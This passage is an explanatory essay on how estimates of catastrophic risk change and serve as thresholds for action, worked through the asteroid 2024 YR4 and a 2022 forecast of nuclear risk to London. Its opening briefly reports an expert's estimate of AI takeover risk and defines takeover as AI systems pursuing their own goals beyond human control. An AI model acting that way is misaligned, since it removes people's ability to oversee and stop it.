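# How expert estimates of catastrophic risk are revised and used as thresholds for policy action

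## What a risk estimate says, how it changes and how it becomes a threshold

A risk estimate is the probability of a stated event within a stated period, under stated conditions. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from decades of claims. Nobody has a comparable record for a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the collapse of an ocean current, so specialists estimate these risks using models, partial analogies and, ultimately, judgement. Governments, companies and private citizens still use the estimates. Some set an action threshold in advance, a probability at or above which someone is to take a specified action.

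Estimates of this kind sometimes change several-fold within months. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an AI takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer stop them, though this need not mean extinction. In a lecture earlier that month, Christiano had said that such a figure is not based on a quantitative model or a class of past cases, and that any number expresses someone's subjective opinion (reprinted in Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Even a reasonable figure does not justify a proposed action if it concerns a different question from the one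 a government faces, or if the action would not change the risk.

### The four parts of an estimate

A usable estimate specifies the event, the horizon (the period within which the event must happen), the conditions, and the person or group whose judgement it is. Omitting any of these changes what the probability means. For example, five engineers studying a dam above a town might give a median estimate of a 2% probability that the dam will release water out of control within ten years if the operator does not rebuild the spillway.

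If the probability of an uncontrolled release is 2%, and only one such release in ten would be large enough to reach the town, the probability that the town floods is 0.2%. A newspaper that prints "2% risk of flooding" has reported the probability of a release as the probability of a flood, overstating the danger tenfold. A similar confusion often arises in discussions of AI over "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People differ on what counts as an existential catastrophe, and many don't say by what date they mean.

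Horizons do as much damage. If the yearly probability of an event is p and stays constant, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1−p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1−p)^n. The probability that the event happens at least once in n years is therefore

1 − (1−p)^n.

A risk of 2% a year comes to about 18% over ten years, while the engineers' 2% over ten years is only about 0.2% a year. The formula assumes a known, constant rate, but forecasters of catastrophe are often unsure whether the hazard exists at all. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a hazard exists and that, if it does, it has a 20% chance of striking each year. Her estimate for the first year is 10%, and her estimate for ten years should be half of 1−0.8^10, or about 45%. Applying the formula to her first-year estimate would give 65%, which is too high because each year without a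 catastrophe is some evidence that the hazard doesn't exist.

Conditions matter most when the estimate is a warning. Suppose the ten-year risk is 2% without a new spillway and 0.4% with one, and the operator has a 75% chance of building it. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.4% = 0.8%. An engineer who says 2% and one who says 0.8% may agree on all of these numbers. The first is giving a conditional estimate, a probability that holds only if a named condition holds, in this case that the spillway isn't built. She may well prefer it because she wants the spillway built.

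A risk estimate depends on whose judgement it reports. Suppose the five engineers separately answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The median is 2%, the mean is 5.5%, and a journalist who interviews only the most worried engineer will print 20%. None of these figures is an arithmetic mistake, but a reader who sees one without its origin cannot tell whether it is the median, the mean or one engineer's answer.

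### Odds and Bayes factors

The standard account of how evidence should change a probability works with odds. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), so 2% is odds of 1 to 49 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not going to happen. To revise, one multiplies:

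new odds = old odds × Bayes factor.

Moving from 2% to 10% therefore takes a Bayes factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. Suppose an inspector finds a kind of crack in the dam that turns up in 54% of dams that go on to fail and 10% of those that do not. The discovery justifies the whole revision. If the crack turned up in 40% of the dams that do not fail, it would justify a move only from 2% to 2.7%, however alarming it looked. Anyone who raises an estimate fivefold needs evidence that is more than five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

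Several smaller discoveries can raise an estimate as much as one large one. Two pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 7/3 raise the estimate from 2% to 4.5% and then to 10%, provided that they are independent of each other both if the event will occur and if it won't. Two reports of the same crack don't meet this condition. The change in percentage points also depends on the starting estimate. Multiplying the odds by 5.4 raises an estimate of 2% to 10%, and one of 10% to 38%.

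Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. On that evidence, a run of minor news stories is likely to push an estimate too far, while a single decisive finding may not push it far enough. Readers cannot tell from the size or speed of a revision alone whether it was too large.

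### How far a forecaster may expect to move

A coherent forecaster's estimate today must also equal the expected value of her estimate tomorrow, a constraint one can check without knowing anything about the evidence. If she expects to be more worried next month, on average over everything she might learn, she already has grounds for being more worried and should raise her estimate now. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) gives the general result that, as information accumulates, the conditional probabilities of a fixed event form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value.

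From this follows a limit on large rises. Let the estimate stand at p, and ask how likely it is ever to reach some higher level q. Whenever it does reach q, the event has at least a probability q of happening from there. So the probability of both reaching q and then suffering the event is at least q times the probability of reaching q. That product cannot exceed p, which is the probability of the event by any route. Dividing by q gives

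probability of ever reaching q ≤ p/q.

If a forecaster's estimate is 2%, there is at most a one-in-five chance that it will ever reach 10%. The chance can be as high as one in five only if her estimate falls to zero in the other four cases, since 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0% = 2%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that her estimate will be 10% within a year, it should be at least 5% today. In an essay on how people's worries about AI grow with each new model, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith states the rule that one should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that one's probability will rise x-fold.

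A forecaster who breaks the rule can, in theory, be led into a certain loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026), which tests prediction procedures for this fault, builds on an older argument by the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis and presents it as a chain of three trades. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster values a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens at $2 today, but on average she expects to value it at $5 next month. A bookmaker buys the ticket from her for $2. He then sells her, for $5, a contract that pays whatever she thinks the ticket is worth next month. A month later, she uses the payment from the contract to buy the ticket back. She has lost $3, whatever she has learned and whether or not the catastrophe happens. Her estimates would be just as inconsistent if the catastrophe were the end of the world and nobody could collect on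 the bet.

An estimate can follow the rule and still be likely to rise. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a passenger on a river boat. He thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that it would kill him if it is there, so he puts his risk of death at 8%. He knows that if there is no waterfall, he will see a sign saying so in a mile. He should therefore expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and raise his estimate to 10%. There is also a 20% chance that he will see the sign and lower it to zero, so the average of his possible future estimates is still 8%. Anyone who faces a small danger that depends on a probable event will likewise probably grow more worried before being relieved. But seeing no sign justifies a rise only from 8% to 10%. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has either learned something else or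 was not being honest with himself at 8%.

Aldous compared the theory with betting prices in the contest for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, where commentators thought an unusual number of candidates had risen and fallen. A result related to the p/q limit implies that, in a race without a favourite, five candidates should reach a 20% chance of winning at some time, and five did. Eight should reach 12.5%, and ten did. Individual forecasters do somewhat worse. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much forecasters change their minds with how much certainty they gain, two quantities that must be equal on average for a coherent forecaster. Over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events changed their forecasts about 20% more than their gain in certainty warranted. It would be surprising if forecasters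 of human extinction did better, because they lack the answers and scores that these people could learn from.

A single large rise in a risk estimate proves little. If a hundred coherent forecasts of unrelated disasters all start at 2%, as many as twenty can reach 10% at some point, though only about two of the disasters will happen. The public hears mainly about the forecasts that reach 10%.

### Six reasons why an estimate can rise

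The limit holds for a single forecaster estimating the risk of a fixed event. Published estimates often rise when the forecaster or the event has changed. Six common reasons for a rise are new evidence, a new model, a corrected error, a changed question or time horizon, a different panel, and the influence of peers.

The Bayes factor directly describes revisions that come from new evidence. An estimate can also change when a specialist adopts a new model that explains the same observations differently. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses the American nuclear test Castle Bravo of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7. A physicist who had noticed the omission before the test would have raised the estimated risk of dangerous fallout without any new measurement. Estimates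 also change when someone corrects a simple mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or the mix-up of imperial and metric units that led to the loss of a NASA Mars spacecraft in 1999.

A risk estimate can rise without anyone learning anything new if the question or time horizon changes. The dam's reported risk rises from about 0.2% to 2% if one report covers a single year and the next covers ten. A change in the panel can also raise the estimate. If the two least worried engineers retire, the median becomes 5%, even though none of the remaining three has changed their mind.

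Peer influence is harder to judge. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already coming to expect that AI would transform the world sooner when he heard an interview with Christiano, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview pushed him further in that direction. This is not irrational, since a well-placed colleague may know things that one does not. But if ten researchers each raise their estimates after listening to the same colleague, an observer who treats all eleven warnings as independent is counting the same evidence eleven times.

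Several of the six can operate at once, and whoever publishes the new figure seldom separates them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

New models and corrected errors raise an awkward point. If experts know that such discoveries happen, they should allow for them beforehand. Ord and colleagues show how. A report that derives a probability for a catastrophe X gives only the probability of X on the assumption that its argument A is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

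P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and supposes that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

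A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed is, if anything, a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny of the leading ones. The flaw can lie in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. There is hardly ever any evidence for P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and the value of one in a thousand used in the example is an assumption. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help, because the conclusion loses its support only if all of them fail.

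Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound changes larger estimates only modestly, and can raise or lower them. An argument might put a risk at 10% and have a one-in-five chance of being unsound. If the estimate without the argument is 2%, the combined estimate is 8.4%; if it is 30%, the combined estimate is 14%. Doubt about an argument is therefore a reason to think a one-in-a-billion estimate may be too low by several orders of magnitude, but a poor reason to dismiss a 10% warning.

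### The break-even rule

Let a catastrophe cause a loss L, let an action cost C, and let the action bring the probability of the catastrophe down from p₀ to p₁. Without the action the expected loss is p₀L. With it, the expected loss is p₁L, plus the cost. The action pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The level of risk matters in this rule only through the size of the reduction, so spending can be justified against a small risk and not against a larger one. Suppose the loss is $100 billion and the action costs $1 billion, so that it must lower the risk by at least one percentage point. A measure that removes a twentieth of a 10% risk lowers it by only half a point and is not worth its cost. If the risk is 2% and a measure removes three quarters of it, the reduction is 1.5 points, which is enough to justify the spending.

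A threshold stated as a probability makes sense only for a particular action with a known effect. If the action removes a fraction f of the risk, it reduces the probability by f × p and is worth its cost when p is above C/(f × L), the break-even probability. This is 1.3% for the measure that removes three quarters of the risk and 20% for the one that removes a twentieth, so revising the estimate from 2% to 10% changes neither decision. At these costs, the revision changes the decision only for measures that remove between a tenth and a half of the risk, because their break-even probabilities lie between 2% and 10%.

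The rule counts only expected losses. Ord and colleagues point out that a risk of some harm is at least as bad as the expected loss, whether one maximises expected value or is averse to risk, so a cautious government would act at somewhat lower probabilities. Any new dangers that the action creates must also be counted against it.

### Thresholds for notice, preparation and action

Because the break-even probability depends on an action's cost and effect, one hazard can properly have several thresholds. If the loss is still $100 billion, a public notice that costs $10 million and averts 1% of the expected loss breaks even at a probability of 1%. Preparations that cost $500 million and avert 10% break even at 5%, and an evacuation that costs $20 billion and averts 80% breaks even at 25%. Notice and preparation also keep the later action possible, a benefit these calculations leave out.

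Asteroid monitoring has official thresholds of the first two kinds. According to *Near Earth Objects*, a page by UN-SPIDER, the United Nations programme for using space data in disasters, the International Asteroid Warning Network proposed issuing a warning at a 1% probability of impact and starting preparedness planning on the ground at 10%, for objects larger than about ten metres that might hit within 20 years. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies prepare to deflect asteroids, is to start planning possible missions when the probability exceeds 1%, the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact would fall within 50 years. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) states that the aim is to agree on which scenarios amount to a credible threat and deserve more than routine attention. None of these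 thresholds requires anyone to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city.

Each probability threshold for asteroids also comes with a size and a date, so the event and the time horizon are set before any particular asteroid appears. If the astronomers' probabilities are accurate, a 1% threshold for notice will produce many false alarms, because about 99 of every 100 objects that reach 1% will miss the Earth.

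## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a probability that crossed an official threshold and then fell to almost zero

2024 YR4 is an asteroid about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. A NASA-funded survey telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Three centres calculate impact risks independently: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy, called NEODyS. They soon estimated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, used interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails to reconstruct what happened next.

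Further observations usually bring such a probability down quickly, but this one rose for more than seven weeks. NASA's estimate was 0.55% on 21 January 2025, and on 27 January all three centres agreed that the probability had passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), its first formal warning outside an exercise, which put the probability at 1.3%. On 18 February NASA's estimate reached 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day. It was 0.28% on 20 February, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). On 24 February IAWN's *Final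 Notification* (2025) gave 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

Astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit from its measured positions among the stars. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. Projected eight years ahead, those orbits place the asteroid at different points along a strip far longer than the Earth is wide. If every position in the strip is equally likely, the probability of an impact is the share of the strip that the Earth covers.

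Suppose the strip of possible asteroid positions is 1,000,000 km long and the Earth covers 13,000 km of it, which makes the probability of impact 1.3%. New measurements then rule out half of the strip. If the Earth is in the remaining half, it covers 13,000 km out of 500,000 km, and the probability doubles to 2.6%. Another halving that keeps the Earth inside raises it to 5.2%. Once measurements rule out the part containing the Earth, the probability drops to zero. The asteroid's path stays the same throughout. ESA (2025) gave this explanation on the day the probability peaked, calling the rise an expected result of better knowledge of the orbit.

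The estimate in this example is coherent in the sense of the previous section. Before each halving, the probability has a 50% chance of doubling and a 50% chance of falling to zero, so its expected value stays at 1.3%. The chance of two doublings in a row is one in four, which is exactly the p/q limit for a fourfold rise. By the same limit, an asteroid at 1% has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 3%. For the actual rise from 1.3% to 3.1%, the limit is 42%, so readers of the January warning had no reason to be astonished by the February figure. The new measurements had ruled out about 58% of the possible positions on the strip, all of them misses.

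The whole climb from 0.05% was much less likely, with a probability of at most about one in 60. But the centres check every newly catalogued asteroid for possible impacts, and newspapers wrote about the one whose probability kept rising.

*The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014), a simulation of an asteroid survey, found that the calculated probability also typically climbs steadily after discovery for asteroids that will hit the Earth. With only one low-precision survey, it may not reach 100% until a few days before impact, even for a 300-metre object first seen a month ahead. The rise in 2024 YR4's probability by 18 February therefore did not show whether it would hit or miss, and the best summary of the evidence was the 3.1% estimate itself.

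Davide Farnocchia, an orbit specialist at NASA's centre, also forecast how the impact probability might change by simulating its development for each orbit that still fitted the data. In its January warning, IAWN told governments that by April the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" or, more likely, fall below 1%. That is consistent with the limit, which allows at most a 6.5% chance of going from 1.3% to 20%. An earlier forecast is harder to reconcile with the limit. Borzych writes that around the full moon of mid-January, Farnocchia saw a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%. That forecast is coherent only if the probability was already at least 0.7%, and NASA's figure on 21 January was 0.55%. Either the estimate had been higher a week earlier, or the 70% depended on an assumption that Borzych leaves out.

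### What the thresholds required

The 1% rule requires IAWN to send a warning. SMPAG, the group of space agencies that would plan a deflection, describes 1% as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late for anyone to act. On 29 January IAWN notified SMPAG and the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informed the member states the next day. A NASA policy directive also required the agency to tell other parts of the American government, and Kelly Fast, its acting planetary defence officer, had done so by email the evening before. These notifications met everyone's obligations under the rule.

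Even in this case, someone had to decide whose estimate counted. Borzych reports that in the week before the warning, NASA's centre put the probability at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. The centres use different methods and judge the quality of the observations independently. A twofold difference matters little to astronomers at that stage, but it can determine whether every government in the world receives a warning. NASA began the formal notifications only after all three estimates had passed 1%.

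The Torino scale grades possible impacts from 0 to 10 by combining their probability with the size of the object, so a large asteroid can reach level 1 at a tiny probability. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on a search for older images of that asteroid, mentions that 2025 FA22, an object of roughly a hundred metres, reached level 1 at 0.012%. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which covers objects with at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of local destruction. Under the official wording, the public and officials should pay attention to a level 3 object if the encounter is less than ten years away, but the scale does not require anyone to do anything else.

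SMPAG's criteria for starting to plan missions are the closest thing to a threshold for deflection. 2024 YR4 met all of them, with an impact probability above 1%, a possible impact less than eight years away and a central size estimate above 50 metres. On 5 February SMPAG nevertheless decided that it was premature to recommend any space mission, and put the question off until late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Borzych explains that NASA and the other agencies treat the criteria as guidance and expected to lose little time by waiting.

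SMPAG's decision to wait was reasonable. Nearly eight years remained, the next three months would bring most of the obtainable evidence, and with an impact probability of 1% to 3%, the planning would very probably have been wasted. If the probability had kept rising, the delay would have left less time to prepare. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer who studied the options informally, found that a spacecraft could in theory leave in December 2025 and reach the asteroid in February 2027. He added that nobody can yet build such a mission that fast, so the delay ruled out little that was achievable. The experience led Borzych to recommend changing the practice exercises, in which planners had traditionally started work on deflection at Torino level 1.

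The probability never reached the 10% threshold for preparations on the ground. At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN agreed to notify governments again if the probability passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid disappeared from view (IAWN, 2025).

### The telescope time that settled the question

The measurements that brought the probability down became harder to make each week as the asteroid receded. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how telescopes with mirrors of about two metres tracked the asteroid up to the peak. Moonlight then stopped all observations from 9 to 15 February. After that, only larger telescopes could obtain useful positions, and IAWN helped observers share their schedules to avoid duplicating work or relying on a single instrument. Observations from the second half of February,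 most of them by some of the largest telescopes on the ground, reduced the probability to almost zero.

This campaign began before the formal warning. The asteroid reached Torino level 1 at the end of December, which drew the attention of the people who track orbits. A Danish telescope in Chile began measuring it in early January, and the astronomer Andrew Rivkin raised the idea of using the James Webb Space Telescope two weeks before IAWN sent the warning. The warning and the meeting on 4 February improved coordination.

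The available instruments partly determined whether the probability passed 1%. If the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had not collapsed in 2020, it could have measured the asteroid's distance until about 2 January. According to Borzych, astronomers would then have reached within a week of discovery the precision that took several months with other telescopes, and there would have been a reasonable chance of the asteroid staying below level 3.

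The closest precedent is Apophis, an asteroid roughly 350 metres across, whose estimated probability of hitting Earth in 2029 reached 2.7% in late 2004. That alert lasted only a few days. Astronomers searched the Spacewatch survey's archive and found images of Apophis taken three months before its discovery, and its positions in those images ruled out the impact. They also searched many archives for 2024 YR4, but found nothing credible from before 25 December, two days before its discovery, so they had to wait for new observations.

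### Headlines about a rising probability

Many headlines presented the better measurements as a growing danger. Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again* appeared at the peak, and within a day its editors had to add that NASA had halved the figure. Britain's *Express* wrote that NASA had doubled the chance of an impact. Isle of Wight Radio's *No chance of impact from asteroid 2024 YR4 say space agencies* described a rise from 1.2% to about 3% as a tripling, though it was closer to 2.6-fold. It also mentioned that the physicist Brian Cox had talked of a possible deflection mission if the risk did not drop.

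An amateur published a fairly accurate map of the line along which the asteroid might hit, but a newspaper redrew the line through several countries that were not on the original, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had declined to publish a detailed map because it would leave out the much longer stretch of space in which the asteroid would miss the Earth, although IAWN's warning did name the regions at risk, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia.

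Borzych examined 70 major articles and judged that most of the reporting was factual and that the episode was generally a public relations success. NASA's planetary defence office ordered the review, so this judgment is partly a self-assessment. Borzych also notes that journalists often asked why the probability kept changing.

Astronomers have suggested several ways of answering. ESA advised its European partners to give the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA's centre proposed a web page of basic facts about each such asteroid, approved in advance so that staff would not need clearance during an alert. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) proposed interpreting each new probability in light of how often earlier alerts came to nothing.

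That record is reassuring, but it cannot show that the calculated probabilities are too high. Only Apophis and 2024 YR4 have reached Torino level 3 or above, and both will miss. Their impact probabilities peaked at 2.7% and 3.1%, which already implied a 94% chance that both would miss. It is more useful to tell people early how far the figure could still rise and that it will more likely fall, as IAWN did in January. Readers can check that warning against what Paul Chodas, the director of NASA's centre, said when the all-clear came, that this was "the outcome we expected all along" (Kyabram Free Press, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 won't hit Earth in 2032*).

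### The Moon

The paths that remained possible for the asteroid after February 2025 all missed the Earth, but some hit the Moon. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7% in late February, and Chodas expected it to fall. Instead it rose to 3.8%, and then to 4.3% after the Webb telescope measured the asteroid's position again in May. This was higher than the probability of an Earth impact had ever been, but it triggered no official warning because neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office has instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon.

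Telescopes on the ground could not see the asteroid again until 2028, but it was just bright enough for the Webb telescope, which photographed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) published the orbits from before and after these images in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. Along the axis that determines whether there is an impact, the old orbit put the asteroid 269,000 km from the Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if it passed between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and width has about 4.2% of its area in this window, close to the published probability of 4.3%. If the new images had halved the error without moving the centre, the probability would have risen again, to about 6%. Instead, they moved the centre to 280,610 km and cut the error to 720 km, which put the window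 about 28 standard errors away.

On 5 March 2026, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and said the asteroid would pass 21,200 km above the Moon's surface. It stressed that the update reflected a more precise estimate of the asteroid's path, not a change in the path itself.

### Why this is the most favourable case

The Webb images also tested the physical model, and no comparable test exists for models of how a nuclear war begins. After eight months without observations, the asteroid was half a standard error from its predicted position. Its orbit depends almost entirely on gravity. De Wit and colleagues calculated that the Yarkovsky effect, a slight push from radiating the Sun's heat unevenly, would widen the uncertainty for 2032 by only 5%.

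Outsiders could also check the estimates, because the Minor Planet Center publishes the positions that observers send it. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) used such observations to compute impact probabilities independently. Japan's space agency did the same with separate software and got similar, slightly lower results. On the day of the peak, the three centres gave 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. These estimates were all above the 1% threshold and differed by a smaller factor than those of January.

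New evidence, one of the six reasons why an estimate can rise, explains nearly all of this case. Astronomers' remeasurements of early images also contributed. The event and the date stayed fixed, and the asteroid, unlike a government or a company, could not react to the forecast.

Luck also helped settle the question only 26 days after the warning. If the asteroid had been on a path closer to Earth, the probability could still have been above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. Governments would then have had to decide whether to attempt a deflection mission based on that last estimate, or wait for new ground-based observations in June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact.

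## Nuclear risk in 2022: forecasts used to decide whether to leave a city

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in London and other Western cities wondered whether to move somewhere safer. One who had already bought emergency supplies wrote that the right response was to leave if the probability was 1% and not to worry if it was 0.001%, but that the hard part was knowing which figure to use. Astronomers can reduce their uncertainty about an asteroid by measuring its position again, but no comparable measurement could narrow this range.

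In March 2022, Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell competition, published an estimate of the risk that a person in London would die in a nuclear explosion within the next month (Samotsvety, 2022). Eight forecasters, five from the group and three from outside it, gave a combined estimate of 24 micromorts, or 24 chances in a million, and the group advised readers not to leave the city. Excluding the highest and lowest forecasts, the estimates ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts.

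### The steps behind the estimate

The forecasters calculated the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. They estimated a 0.067% chance that a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia would kill at least one person within the month. If that happened, they saw an 18% chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London, a 25% chance that an alert and well-informed resident would fail to get out beforehand, and a 78% chance that someone still there would die. The product is about 0.0024%, or 24 micromorts.

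Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, reached the first of these probabilities using a rule by the mathematician Laplace. The rule gives an event that has not occurred in n years a probability of 1/(n+2) of occurring in the next year. Sempere counted 69 years without a nuclear exchange since 1953, which gave 1/71, or 1.4% a year. He halved this because the rule tends to overestimate, and arrived at about 0.06% a month. His colleague Eli Lifland started from 0.1% a year and multiplied it by ten because of the crisis, which comes to about 0.08% a month.

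Sempere's calculation does not refer to Ukraine. A reader objected that most of the danger of nuclear war comes in a few bad months, such as those around the Cuban missile crisis, so an average is a poor guide to the risk in March 2022. Misha Yagudin, another of the forecasters, answered with a version of the p/q limit. He thought a serious worsening over Ukraine had been at least 10% likely in advance, so the risk during it could be at most ten times the average. The reader accepted the argument and lowered their estimate.

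### From micromorts to hours

A person with 50 years left to live has about 438,000 hours ahead, so a risk of one micromort shortens their life by 26 minutes on average. A month in London carried a risk of 24 micromorts, an average loss of about 10 hours, and the range of 7 to 61 micromorts meant a loss of 3 to 27 hours. The forecasters thought most people would lose more than that in work and inconvenience if they moved out.

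Under the break-even rule, someone who would lose the equivalent of a 40-hour working week by leaving for a month should leave only if the risk is above 91 micromorts, nearly four times the estimate. Someone who could work just as well from a relative's house in the country, and would lose only five hours, should have left, because their threshold is 11 micromorts, which is below the estimate. On these figures, the advice to stay was sound for most readers but not all.

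Leaving might not have removed the whole risk. Scoblic and Mandel (2022) argued in a commentary for CNN that nobody can escape a strategic nuclear war, because it would destroy the economy and poison the planet. If leaving London only halved a person's chance of dying, the break-even point for losing 40 hours would double to 182 micromorts.

The estimate of 24 micromorts assumes that a person stays for now and flees if things get worse. For someone who would stay whatever happened, the 25% step no longer applies and the risk is 94 micromorts, or about 41 hours. Being ready to leave later was therefore worth about 30 hours, three times what someone with that plan could gain by leaving at once.

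### Where a nuclear specialist disagreed

At the end of March, J. Peter Scoblic, a historian of nuclear strategy who had worked on the New START arms treaty for a US Senate committee, published a critique and, somewhat reluctantly, his own estimate. He thought there was a 5% chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Together, these give a 1.25% chance of nuclear war per year, or about 0.10% per month. After his other steps, he arrived at a risk of 370 micromorts.

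| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Informed resident fails to escape | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Person still in London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death for the month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts | 15 |

The steps on escalation and escape together account for a factor of ten. The larger total of 370 micromorts reverses the advice for many people, since it means an expected loss of about 162 hours, or nearly a week of life. However, Scoblic did not tell anyone to leave. He thought conventional fighting would almost certainly come first, so a Londoner might reasonably wait for that before leaving.

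On escalation, Scoblic objected that an estimate of 18% implies strong confidence that a nuclear war already under way would not reach London. Strategists have argued since the 1950s over whether anyone could control such a war. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on administrative and political centres, and John Hyten, then the head of US Strategic Command, said after a 2018 exercise that the exercise ends in global nuclear war every time. Scoblic considered 50% reasonable for such an open question, then raised his estimate to 65%.

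Yagudin and Sempere replied that an open question need not be given a probability of 50%. The exchange might be a single accident, stay within Ukraine, stay within Europe or reach cities such as London, and someone with no other information would give each of these outcomes 25%. Because both sides want to survive, the last outcome should get less than that. Scoblic pointed out that one could just as well divide containment into one battlefield, one region, all of Ukraine and Ukraine with its neighbours, which would make an attack on London look very unlikely. He was right, but his own starting point of 50% has the same weakness, because it comes from listing only two outcomes.

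The disagreement about escape was largely a misunderstanding. Scoblic had imagined people trying to leave along with everyone else once nuclear war had begun in Europe. The forecasters meant readers who had decided beforehand what would make them leave, as the podcaster Robert Wiblin had done in a published list. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance, though he doubted how many would keep to their plan and stay away for months. Replacing his 70% chance of failing to escape with the forecasters' 25% lowers his estimate to about 130 micromorts. The forecasters said this put him within the range of their own answers, but their highest was 112.5. At 130 micromorts, it would still be worth losing a working week to leave.

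They also criticised Scoblic's use of Luisa Rodríguez's collection of earlier estimates. The arithmetic mean of those estimates is 0.38% a year, but they preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 0.13%. Scoblic conceded that this would lower his figure of 1.25% somewhat, though it is unclear why, since he had calculated it by multiplying 5% by 25%, without using the average.

Scoblic also objected to using micromorts at all. Ten hours a month is about 20 minutes a day, and he complained that this equates the apocalypse with a short nap. The unit seems reasonable for a private decision about where to sleep, but a government has to add up everyone's risk. With 1.6 million people in central London, the forecasters' probabilities imply about 150 expected deaths in that one month in central London alone if nobody escapes.

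Each side later misquoted the other. In June, Scoblic and Mandel reported that the forecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a Russian nuclear attack on London before February 2023. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* corrects this, stating that 0.8% was the annualised probability of any nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia that killed at least one person. The forecasters gave an 18% chance that such an exchange would reach London, so their probability of an attack on the city was about 0.14%. In October, they attributed to Scoblic a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, when he had given 5% to a conventional war within a year. This error raised the monthly probability of an attack on London attributed to him from 0.07% to 3.2%.

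### Seven orders of magnitude

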